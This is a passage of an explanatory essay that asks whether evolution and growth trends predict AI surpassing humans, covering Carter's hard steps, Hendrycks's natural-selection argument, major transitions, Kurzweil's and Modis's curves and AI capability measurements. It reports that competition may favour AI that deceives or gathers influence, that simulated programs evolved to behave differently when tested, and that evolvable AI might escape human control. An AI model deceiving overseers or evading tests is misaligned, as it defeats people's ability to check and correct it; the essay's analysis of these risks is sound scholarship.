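*Complexity and technological evolution* found the evidence for an overall rise in technological complexity "scarce and inconclusive", and suggests that people who see one may be generalising from a few spectacular cases such as the Apollo missions. Companies are deliberately trying to make AI more capable, however, which is a drive in McShea's sense. The passive trend in life therefore can't show whether AI will go on improving or stop, because the cause of improvement is different.

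### Was intelligence a lucky accident?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life is very unlikely. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly half the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared much earlier, and if it normally took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. He therefore concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star lasts. On the few planets where intelligence does evolve, it must appear before the star dies, and probably not very early.

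Carter attributed the delay to a small number of *hard steps*, each essential to intelligent life and each unlikely to happen in the time available. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* rises roughly as *t*ⁿ. If they are all completed before the planet becomes uninhabitable, the last one happens, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. That is halfway through for one step and two-thirds for two, which is why Carter first proposed one or two. Later models suggested that the Earth has only 1 to 1.9 billion habitable years left, which would mean that humans appeared 70 to 80 per cent of the way through its habitable period. Carter reconsidered the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Five steps give an average of 83 per cent.

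The usual candidates for improbable steps in evolution are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues doubt that this makes them improbable, because evidence of other occurrences may have vanished. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organelle for photosynthesis. Then they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had acquired one separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that this had happened twice. A first success can also prevent a second by filling the available niche. Humans may have done this to the Neanderthals, though researchers still debate why they died out.

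Mills and colleagues also offer the reason for delay that Carter couldn't think of. Judging by the highest settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Fire in the open air needs about 88 per cent of today's level. On this account, humans arrived late because conditions on Earth couldn't support them earlier, and something like them might be fairly probable on similar planets. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, but propose testing the two accounts by looking for signs of life and technology on other Earth-like planets. Such signs should be common if there were no hard steps.

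If Carter is right, intelligence came from a run of luck, and past luck doesn't make another advance more likely. If Mills and colleagues are right, something like human intelligence may be a likely result of oxygen and time, but changes in the atmosphere have no bearing on whether humans will build a greater intelligence. People also make the list of steps by starting with humans and working back to what they needed, and a botanist could do the same for orchids. Carter rejected the idea that evolution is progress towards humans, calling it "unduly anthropocentric".

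### Does evolution favour complexity?

Several scientists have proposed a law that complexity must increase, which would give the idea of stages much firmer support. Robert Hazen, Michael Wong and colleagues suggested in 2023 that "functional information" increases in any system where many arrangements form and some are selected for what they do. Assembly theory measures the minimum number of joining steps needed to build an object. Under this theory, finding many copies of an object that needs many steps is evidence of selection.

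The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch attacked claims of this kind in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025). He complained that physicists, chemists and geologists were announcing new principles of evolution, some presented as equivalent to physical laws, apparently without knowing existing evolutionary theory. *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, supports him and argues that biology has generalisations rather than laws that always hold.

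Lynch had long held that much complexity arises because selection is weak. Chance outweighs selection when a mutation's disadvantage is smaller than roughly one divided by the population size. Suppose an extra stretch of DNA reduces its carrier's fitness by one part in a million. Selection will remove it from a population of a hundred million bacteria, but it can spread by chance among 10,000 large animals. Large animals therefore accumulate extra DNA, some of which later becomes useful. If Lynch is right, complexity in their genomes often begins as a slight defect that selection failed to remove. His theory is about genomes, so selection could still have favoured larger brains in particular animals.

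Not every biologist shares his irritation. *Assembly Theory*, written by a biologist, calls the theory "intriguing and worth considering" and says other biologists have done more shouting than arguing. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* quotes McShea's remark that increasing complexity is "still the conventional wisdom". Some authors make the stronger claim that the rise is exponential. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) cites life 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells 2 billion years ago, multicellular organisms 1 billion years ago and the genus *Homo* 3 million years ago. But these dates are almost evenly spaced, so they make an exponential curve only if each stage was several times as complex as the one before, and there is no agreed way to measure complexity.

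### Can AI systems evolve?

Even without a general trend, machines could continue evolution if natural selection acted on them. It acts wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others, whether or not the individuals have genes or cells.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies release many different models. A new version resembles the old one because developers reuse its design and training data, and sometimes train the new version on the old one's output. Models that suit their users run on more machines and have more successors.

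Suppose two families of models each have 50 copies, and the first triples while the second doesn't grow. Their shares are then 75 and 25 per cent, and after another round like this they would be 90 and 10 per cent, even though the second family still has 50 copies. The same arithmetic applies to brands of bread, which also vary, keep their recipes and sell in different amounts. The conditions are therefore easy to meet, and meeting them doesn't show that the winners will be dangerous or even clever, because that depends on what causes a model to be copied more.

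Hendrycks expects competition to reward the wrong traits. A company that hands decisions to AI may outperform one that keeps people in charge, and an AI system that deceives or gathers influence may spread further than one that doesn't. He recommends building safer motives into AI agents, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

How AI evolves depends largely on who or what does the selecting. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting. Farmers deliberately bred docile cattle, while hospitals accidentally selected for antibiotic-resistant bacteria by killing the ones that weren't resistant. Current AI is much closer to the cattle, since a company can withdraw a popular model at any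 time. But breeders don't always select for intelligence. Dogs, pigs and sheep have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives. Buyers pay for more capable AI, but also for AI that is cheap or agreeable.

Breeders can also fail. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs in a simulation from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that had sped up. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of such cases by Joel Lehman and colleagues, the programs evolved to stop copying whenever the inputs matched those of the test, and copied quickly everywhere else. This took no planning by the programs, because Ofria's test spared the ones that happened to behave that way.

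Evolvable AI could also change much faster than animals. According to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The authors want people to keep absolute central control over how AI systems reproduce. The technology site Stuff reports that they consider catastrophe less likely if people control this reproduction as breeders do with animals, though a system could still escape.

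Hendrycks's argument is weaker where developers redesign their systems deliberately, because they can remove a harmful trait before selection spreads it. But they have to notice the trait first and be willing to give up any sales it brings. Competition could make them unwilling even if they would all prefer a safer market. Natural selection is therefore a pressure on AI development that people can resist as long as they control the copying of AI systems.

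### Is AI a major transition?

Sutton calls the shift from replication to design a "major transition", a term that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made famous in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Their two main criteria were that a transition changes how living things store and pass on information, and that entities that once reproduced independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The origin of complex cells meets both. Their ancestors were separate microbes, one of which ended up inside another and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live alone.

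The original list of eight also included the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Critics objected that people can still have children without belonging to a larger organism. Many biologists now require a transition to produce a new kind of individual on which selection can act. By this standard, the transitions don't form a ladder towards intelligence. Mills and colleagues point out that colonies of naked mole-rats and the Portuguese man o' war qualify, while the origin of humans doesn't.

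Computing has a better claim under the first criterion, because it is a new way to store and pass on information. Partridge, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Broadening Ontologization Design*, place it after speech, writing and printing in a series of such changes. To meet the second criterion, AI would have to become part of something that reproduces.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks this could happen, and described how in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). An outside arrangement can make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have evolved a way to do so. In an experiment he reports, researchers mixed red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the communities in 30 wells and used samples from each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing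 green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both colours survived, because selection on whole communities had overcome the green cells' advantage within them.

Laws or customs could do for people and AI what the researchers did for the bacteria. Rainey imagines a rule that every person must carry an AI device, and that parents must copy its contents to their children's devices. Families would then pass on combinations of genes and software. If some combinations led to more surviving children, selection would act on them. People might eventually come to need the device, making the rule unnecessary. Rainey argues that AI differs from a hammer, which parents can also hand down, because a hammer barely responds to its owner, whereas AI learns from people and changes what they do. He also fears that a state or a religious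 group could tamper with what children inherit.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes today's large language models as persisting without reproducing, because companies keep retraining and updating them. Such systems can change the conditions under which people evolve without forming a new evolutionary individual with them. He sees two ways such an individual could form. AI systems could form lineages of their own and then enter partnerships with people, or each generation could inherit AI as part of growing up. Rainey and Michael Hochberg had raised the possibility of such a merger in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025).

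Blaise Agüera y Arcas puts more weight on merging in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life has become more complex largely because separate things joined together, and that human intelligence is already collective. In a simulation, he and his colleagues took thousands of short random strings of code, repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result as a program and split it again. After millions of these interactions, strings that copied themselves took over, although nothing in the set-up rewarded copying. He regards people and their machines as partners in this kind of merger, since neither could now survive in anything like its present form without the other. He sees AI as an extension of human intelligence rather than a rival species.

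Dependence of this sort doesn't meet the second criterion. A city depends on its farms, but the two don't reproduce together. The simulation shows that copying can start by itself, which is interesting for the study of life's origin, but it doesn't show that people and AI will come to reproduce together.

Rainey's scheme has trouble with inheritance. He says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as units only if babies got their microbes strictly from their mothers and picked up no others later. Software falls far short of this condition. A company can update a billion devices overnight, which erases the differences between families that selection would need. A human generation also lasts more than 20 years, so a device inherited from a parent would be obsolete long before the grandchildren were born. A law could forbid updates, but few people would want to live with software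 that was decades old.

McShea raised similar doubts about human societies in *Four Reasons for Scepticism about a Human Major Transition in Social Individuality* (2023). Complex adaptations are built through success at producing offspring, but societies succeed mostly by lasting and growing, and seldom by producing offspring societies. In real transitions, the parts also lose complexity. Human mitochondria, for instance, keep only 37 genes of their own. McShea found little sign of such a loss in people. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* adds that researchers have no way to check their guesses about a higher-level individual that is only beginning to emerge or doesn't exist.

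Szathmáry warned in the HUN-REN release of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement wouldn't meet the second criterion he helped to write, because people wouldn't become parts of anything. It would be more like the spread of mammals after the dinosaurs died out. A closer precedent might be the contagious cancers that Rainey discusses. The facial tumour of Tasmanian devils began as the cells of one animal and now spreads from devil to devil as a separate lineage that kills its hosts. So a lineage can produce something that breaks away and evolves at its expense. But the tumour copies itself, and AI systems would fit this precedent only if they could do the same without human help.

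Merging with AI might not be much comfort either. According to a statement carried by the science news service idw, "many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy", though they led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is good for the whole, but people would be the parts. The whole would not necessarily have a mind, since even an oak tree is an evolutionary individual without one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI pair could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation before it counted as a single mind.

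## What growth curves and measurements of AI can show

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. He says that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity. He bases these dates on trends in computing, which he regards as the latest part of an acceleration that began before life did.

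### Kurzweil's law and his chart

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the methods the previous stage produced. A successful process also attracts more resources, so the rate of growth increases too. He argued that when one method reaches its limit, another replaces it, and he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to provide exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. By his estimate, the pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

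In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he divided the history of the universe by where information is held:

1. Physics and chemistry: in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology: in DNA.
3. Brains: in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology: in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, which begins with the Singularity.
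6. "The universe wakes up": intelligence spreads through matter and energy everywhere.

Humanity is now in the fourth epoch, so the last two are predictions.

His evidence for acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point on it is a milestone, such as the first mammals or the invention of agriculture. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The gap between the origin of life and complex cells is two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web is 14 years. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step of the same length multiplies the number of years by the same amount. The points fall close to a straight line.

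### Why the line is straight

Three events that happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago have gaps of 900 and 90 years between them. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points lie on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. This is true of any events with those dates, even unrelated ones.

More generally, if each event on a list happened *r* times as long ago as the next one, the gap after an event *t* years ago is *t*(1 − 1/*r*). Plotted against *t* on logarithmic axes, these gaps form a straight line with a slope of one. Real lists are less regular, but much of the irregularity is hard to see on a chart that covers ten powers of ten. The line requires only that people list events more and more densely towards the present, which they would do if history had accelerated or if they simply remembered recent events better.

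Kurzweil tried to rule out bias by combining fifteen lists of events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. This addresses the objection that he picked the events himself, but not the objection that everyone who wrote the lists lived at about the same time.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made that point in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, after producing a list of his own. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and found a major development near each power of two, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa (512 lifetimes) to the first commercial computers (one lifetime). But he advised readers to be sceptical, because a historian in 1525 could have found a similar pattern. European printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began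 about 24 years after that. Since the second gap is half the first, the historian could have concluded that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suspected that such patterns appear because people give about the same amount of memory to each period, although each period is twice as long as the one after it.

Kevin Kelly made a related objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that Kurzweil's chart, if drawn in 1800, would have put the Singularity in 1800. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to the present, which implied that the Singularity was already happening.

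Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a line when the time axis is logarithmic. He wrote that the charts were meant only to show that there had been acceleration. He is right about the mathematics, but that means the chart can't support a date. His reply also doesn't answer Schmidhuber's objection, because unequal memory would produce the same appearance of acceleration.

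### Modis and the S-curve

Kurzweil took much of his data from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who became one of his harshest critics. Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* how weak the data were. Only one list, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, both included dates and ran from the Big Bang to modern times. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied a list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list was Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

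Modis's own method has a similar weakness. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the major milestones were equally important, which gives

$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta t_i}$$

where Δ*C* is the change, *I* the constant importance and Δ*t* the gap. Change is therefore just the gap turned upside down, and any bias in how people choose milestones passes straight into the result. Modis was aware of this. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He conceded that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern.

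His main argument is that no growth stays exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run short of grass, and their numbers follow an S-shaped *logistic* curve:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, this curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it has reached 13 per cent of the ceiling, the exponential is only 15 per cent higher.

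Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to his milestones. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022, and it has clearly failed. The logistic curve predicted milestones in 2033 and 2078. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than the logistic curve had predicted, and moved his forecast for the next one to about 2050. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events on his revised list, though he checked and edited them.

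The resemblance between the two curves is also a problem for Modis, because early data that can't distinguish them can't show where the ceiling is either. In 2012 he thought that Internet use had already levelled off at 72 per cent of Americans and would level off at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and Europe. Today more than 90 per cent of Americans and more than half of people elsewhere use it. He had allowed for a second wave of growth later, but if that can happen, a levelling-off may be only a pause.

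Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, with its own ceiling. Neither can tell from the shape of the curve whether growth will continue, because that depends on whether engineers find another method in time.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economists can at least try to measure economic output in the same unit for every period, which is an advantage over milestones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth described them well. In his fit, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 909 years under farming, and every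 6.3 years under industry.

By Hanson's figures, the world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson concluded only that his figures "weakly" suggest such a mode within a century. Two years earlier, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had given longer doubling times, from one month to four years.

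The fitted curve for industry approaches a doubling time of six years, but the economy has never grown that fast. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson put the actual doubling time at about 15 years and expected it to fall slowly towards that figure. The doubling time has lengthened instead. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists successive doublings of world output that took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

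The older data are also very uncertain. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the figures for foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". Other people see no separate modes in the data. An analysis from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy describes a single process in which the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. In the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller said that with such bad data, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument.

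Even if the three modes are real, they provide only two transitions to generalise from. If a third transition happens and its speed-up comes from the same distribution as the first two, the chance that it falls between them in size is one in three. The figures don't show that a third will happen, so forecasting one requires identifying what would cause it.

### Good's argument and the exponent

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last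 invention people would ever need to make.

The argument gives a reason to expect improvement, but not at any particular speed. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and a better designer might need years of experiments to find it. Kelly also pointed out that a mind may be able to create its equal but not its superior. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the process as reinvesting cognition, much as a company reinvests its profits, and treats the rate of return as an open problem.

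A simple equation makes the disagreement easier to see:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{a}$$

*I* is the intelligence of the system that does the research, *c* sets the overall pace, and *a* measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further progress. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.5 a year.

| | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| After 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
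| After 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| After 4 years | 4 | 7.39 | no limit |

When *a* is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *a* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. No real system can reach infinity, because it would run out of chips, electricity or time for experiments, but it could change a great deal before running out.

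People who disagree about whether there will be an explosion mostly disagree about the value of *a*. After a year the three cases differ by at most about 14 per cent, which a small error in *c* could hide. By the time the difference is obvious, the fastest case is far ahead.

The value of *a* also depends on how one measures intelligence. If a machine's *I* grows exponentially, the logarithm of *I* grows in a straight line, so a researcher who used the logarithm as the measure would find an *a* of zero for the same machine.

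### What the current measurements show

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, as Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Epoch found that progress became about 90 per cent faster after April 2024. Since then scores have risen almost steadily, by 14 to 16 points a year, so the index shows one clear increase in speed but no continuing acceleration. Steady growth on this scale could still be exponential on another, because a point at 160 does not necessarily represent the same amount of intelligence as a point at 130.

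METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a unit with a more obvious meaning. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a correction that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

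This series has now reached the limit of what the test can reliably measure. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, the test can't show how much longer a task it could manage. The curve is therefore missing its most recent part, which would be the most useful for detecting an explosion. The tasks are also mostly in software, and a model fails about half of those at its stated length.

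Good's argument concerns AI that improves AI, so the companies' internal figures bear on it more directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that the intern needed human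 help on more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time, which includes the time people spend choosing questions, waiting for experiments and deciding whether to believe the results.

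In an outside test, AI agents had difficulty with that last stage. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave Claude agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how common such failures are, but they do show that writing the code and doing the research are different achievements, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to *a*.

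### Fast and slow forecasts

Seven doublings would take METR's horizon from 16 hours to about 2,000, roughly a working year. Counting from METR's test of Mythos Preview in March 2026, that would happen in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in spring 2030 if it doubles every seven. Many fast forecasts rest on extrapolations like this one. Anthropic says that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. More than 20 researchers offered a tentative extrapolation in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028 (Exame, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, September 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60 per cent chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive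 AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, May 2026).

The best support for these forecasts is that the trends have continued through several changes of method, as Kurzweil would predict. People who expected an early slowdown have mostly been wrong so far.

Those who expect slower progress can point to the cost of continuing these trends. Four large technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*. After five more years at that growth rate, they would be spending over $12 trillion a year, about a tenth of current world output. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then, and progress would slow with it unless better methods or AI systems that do research compensated. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has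 written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence at all, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 2047. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

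The 2028 and 2050 dates differ partly because they are for different things. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark's forecast covers only the work of building AI, which suits machines unusually well because a computer can test much of it automatically. Someone could consistently accept both dates if they believed that success in AI research would take a long time to spread to law, medicine and management, though anyone who expects Good's intelligence explosion would deny that.

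### Why the curves don't join

Kurzweil's account depends on a single curve that runs from early life through humans to AI. The data on life are brain volumes, neuron counts and the dates of milestones, while the data on AI are test scores and hours of human work. There are no Epoch scores for crows or *Homo erectus*, for example. Plotting both records on one chart requires a rule for converting one unit into the other, and the choice of rule determines whether the curve bends where the records meet.

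Kurzweil compares mammals, the most advanced of which gained about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, with computers, which he said doubled their capacity every year. He grants that neither brain size nor computing capacity determines intelligence by itself. Computation may be a natural unit for comparing brains and computers, since both process information, but a machine can match the brain on that measure without matching its intelligence. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what a human brain does would take at most 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A Japanese supercomputer passed that figure in 2011, so a curve of computing power would have shown machines overtaking people that year, but the supercomputer was nowhere near human intelligence because nobody had the software.

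Legg and Hutter's measure would provide a common unit, but nobody can calculate it. Researchers could instead give the same tasks to animals, people and AI systems, but the tasks would have to be simple enough for the animals, which would exclude most of what people and AI systems are good at. Even on a common scale, a passive trend in animals would not help predict how far companies can improve AI.

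## Philosophical arguments about what humans cannot conceive

One can ask what dogs, people and machines are each able to think about, even without a common scale for comparing them. A dog knows where its food tins are kept, how the opener sounds and roughly when dinner comes, so it can predict dinner quite well. But it doesn't know that miners dug up the ore for the steel or that its owner paid for the tin, and no explanation would help. It doesn't notice that it is missing anything, either. Human brains also evolved, so there are probably facts that humans can't grasp. A higher intelligence might work with such facts every day, and people would see only the results.

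This argument by analogy is only as strong as the similarity between dogs and people. Several thinkers have tried to give it a firmer basis.

### McGinn on consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, defined *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Closure says nothing against the thing itself, since electrons are real even though monkeys can't conceive of them. McGinn's example for humans is whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

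1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, because the alternative is a miracle.
2. People could discover this property only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience reveals pains and colours, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no shape, size or movement of its parts would make it intelligible that it feels anything.
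5. Scientists can infer things they can't see, but only things that help to explain what they do see. Consciousness isn't among the things anyone sees in brain tissue, so this kind of inference will never lead to its explanation.
6. People are therefore closed to the property.

The fifth step is the easiest to doubt. Neuroscientists have to explain what their subjects report as well as what happens in brain tissue. If a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the patient reports a tingling hand, that report is part of the data. McGinn could answer that reports show only which experiences go with which brain states, and that the link between them remains just as baffling. But this answer relies on our bafflement, and he concedes that a long history of failure is merely suggestive.

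If McGinn is right, more intelligence of the same kind wouldn't help. He suspects that the missing theory is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still not find it if they formed their concepts of the brain from perception and introspection. He can just about imagine a mind that formed all its concepts the way people form mathematical ones, and such a mind might find the problem easy. So a machine could solve the problem because it formed concepts differently from people, even if it weren't more intelligent in the ordinary sense.

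### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally that science depends on mental capacities that, like the human body, have a definite inborn structure. The structure that makes some achievements possible rules out others, much as an embryo that grows arms doesn't grow wings. Evolution doesn't guarantee that people can form every true theory. Chomsky therefore divides questions into *problems*, which humans have the mental capacity to solve, and *mysteries*, which they don't, although another kind of creature might. He considers the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

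Chomsky also regards human thought as unbounded. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he credits Descartes with seeing that people use ordinary language in endlessly new ways. This is consistent with limits on what humans can conceive, because an infinite range of thoughts can still exclude some, just as the infinite set of even numbers excludes every odd number.

But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that anything is beyond human understanding. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, argues that biology constrains how people represent the world, but that this doesn't mean there are parts of it they can't represent. Alien scientists with very different brains might have a theory of the planets that no human could understand, while humans had their own theory of the same planets. Similarly, people might be unable to follow an AI's explanation of something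 but still find one of their own. Chomsky could correctly reply that nobody has shown that every fact has a version suited to human minds.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection, which Maarten Boudry recounts in a 2019 essay for The Conversation. A dog can't even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and can refine the question as they learn more, so their position isn't much like the dog's.

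McGinn had anticipated something like this. He imagined a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could observe that a gas in a sealed container presses harder when it gets hotter, and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the idea of molecules. This shows that a mind could understand a question and still be puzzled by it for ever, though McGinn's only example of permanent puzzlement is imaginary.

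### Wolpert on the cost of thinking

Dennett's objection doesn't apply to questions that people are unable to ask, which the physicist David Wolpert examines in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He starts with the large amount of energy that brains use. High abstract intelligence has been extremely rare in the history of life, and Wolpert doubts that this is merely because it is complicated, since eyesight, immune systems and the ability to pick out one voice in a noisy room are complicated too, yet common. He argues that abstract thought usually takes more energy than its benefits to an animal justify, so that in evolutionary terms "it is stupid to be smart". Humans should therefore have evolved about as much of it as a sociable omnivore needed in the African forest and savannah.

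If a complete science requires mental abilities that neither helped our ancestors survive nor came as an unavoidable by-product of abilities that did, then humans would not have evolved the abilities science requires, and human science will never be complete.

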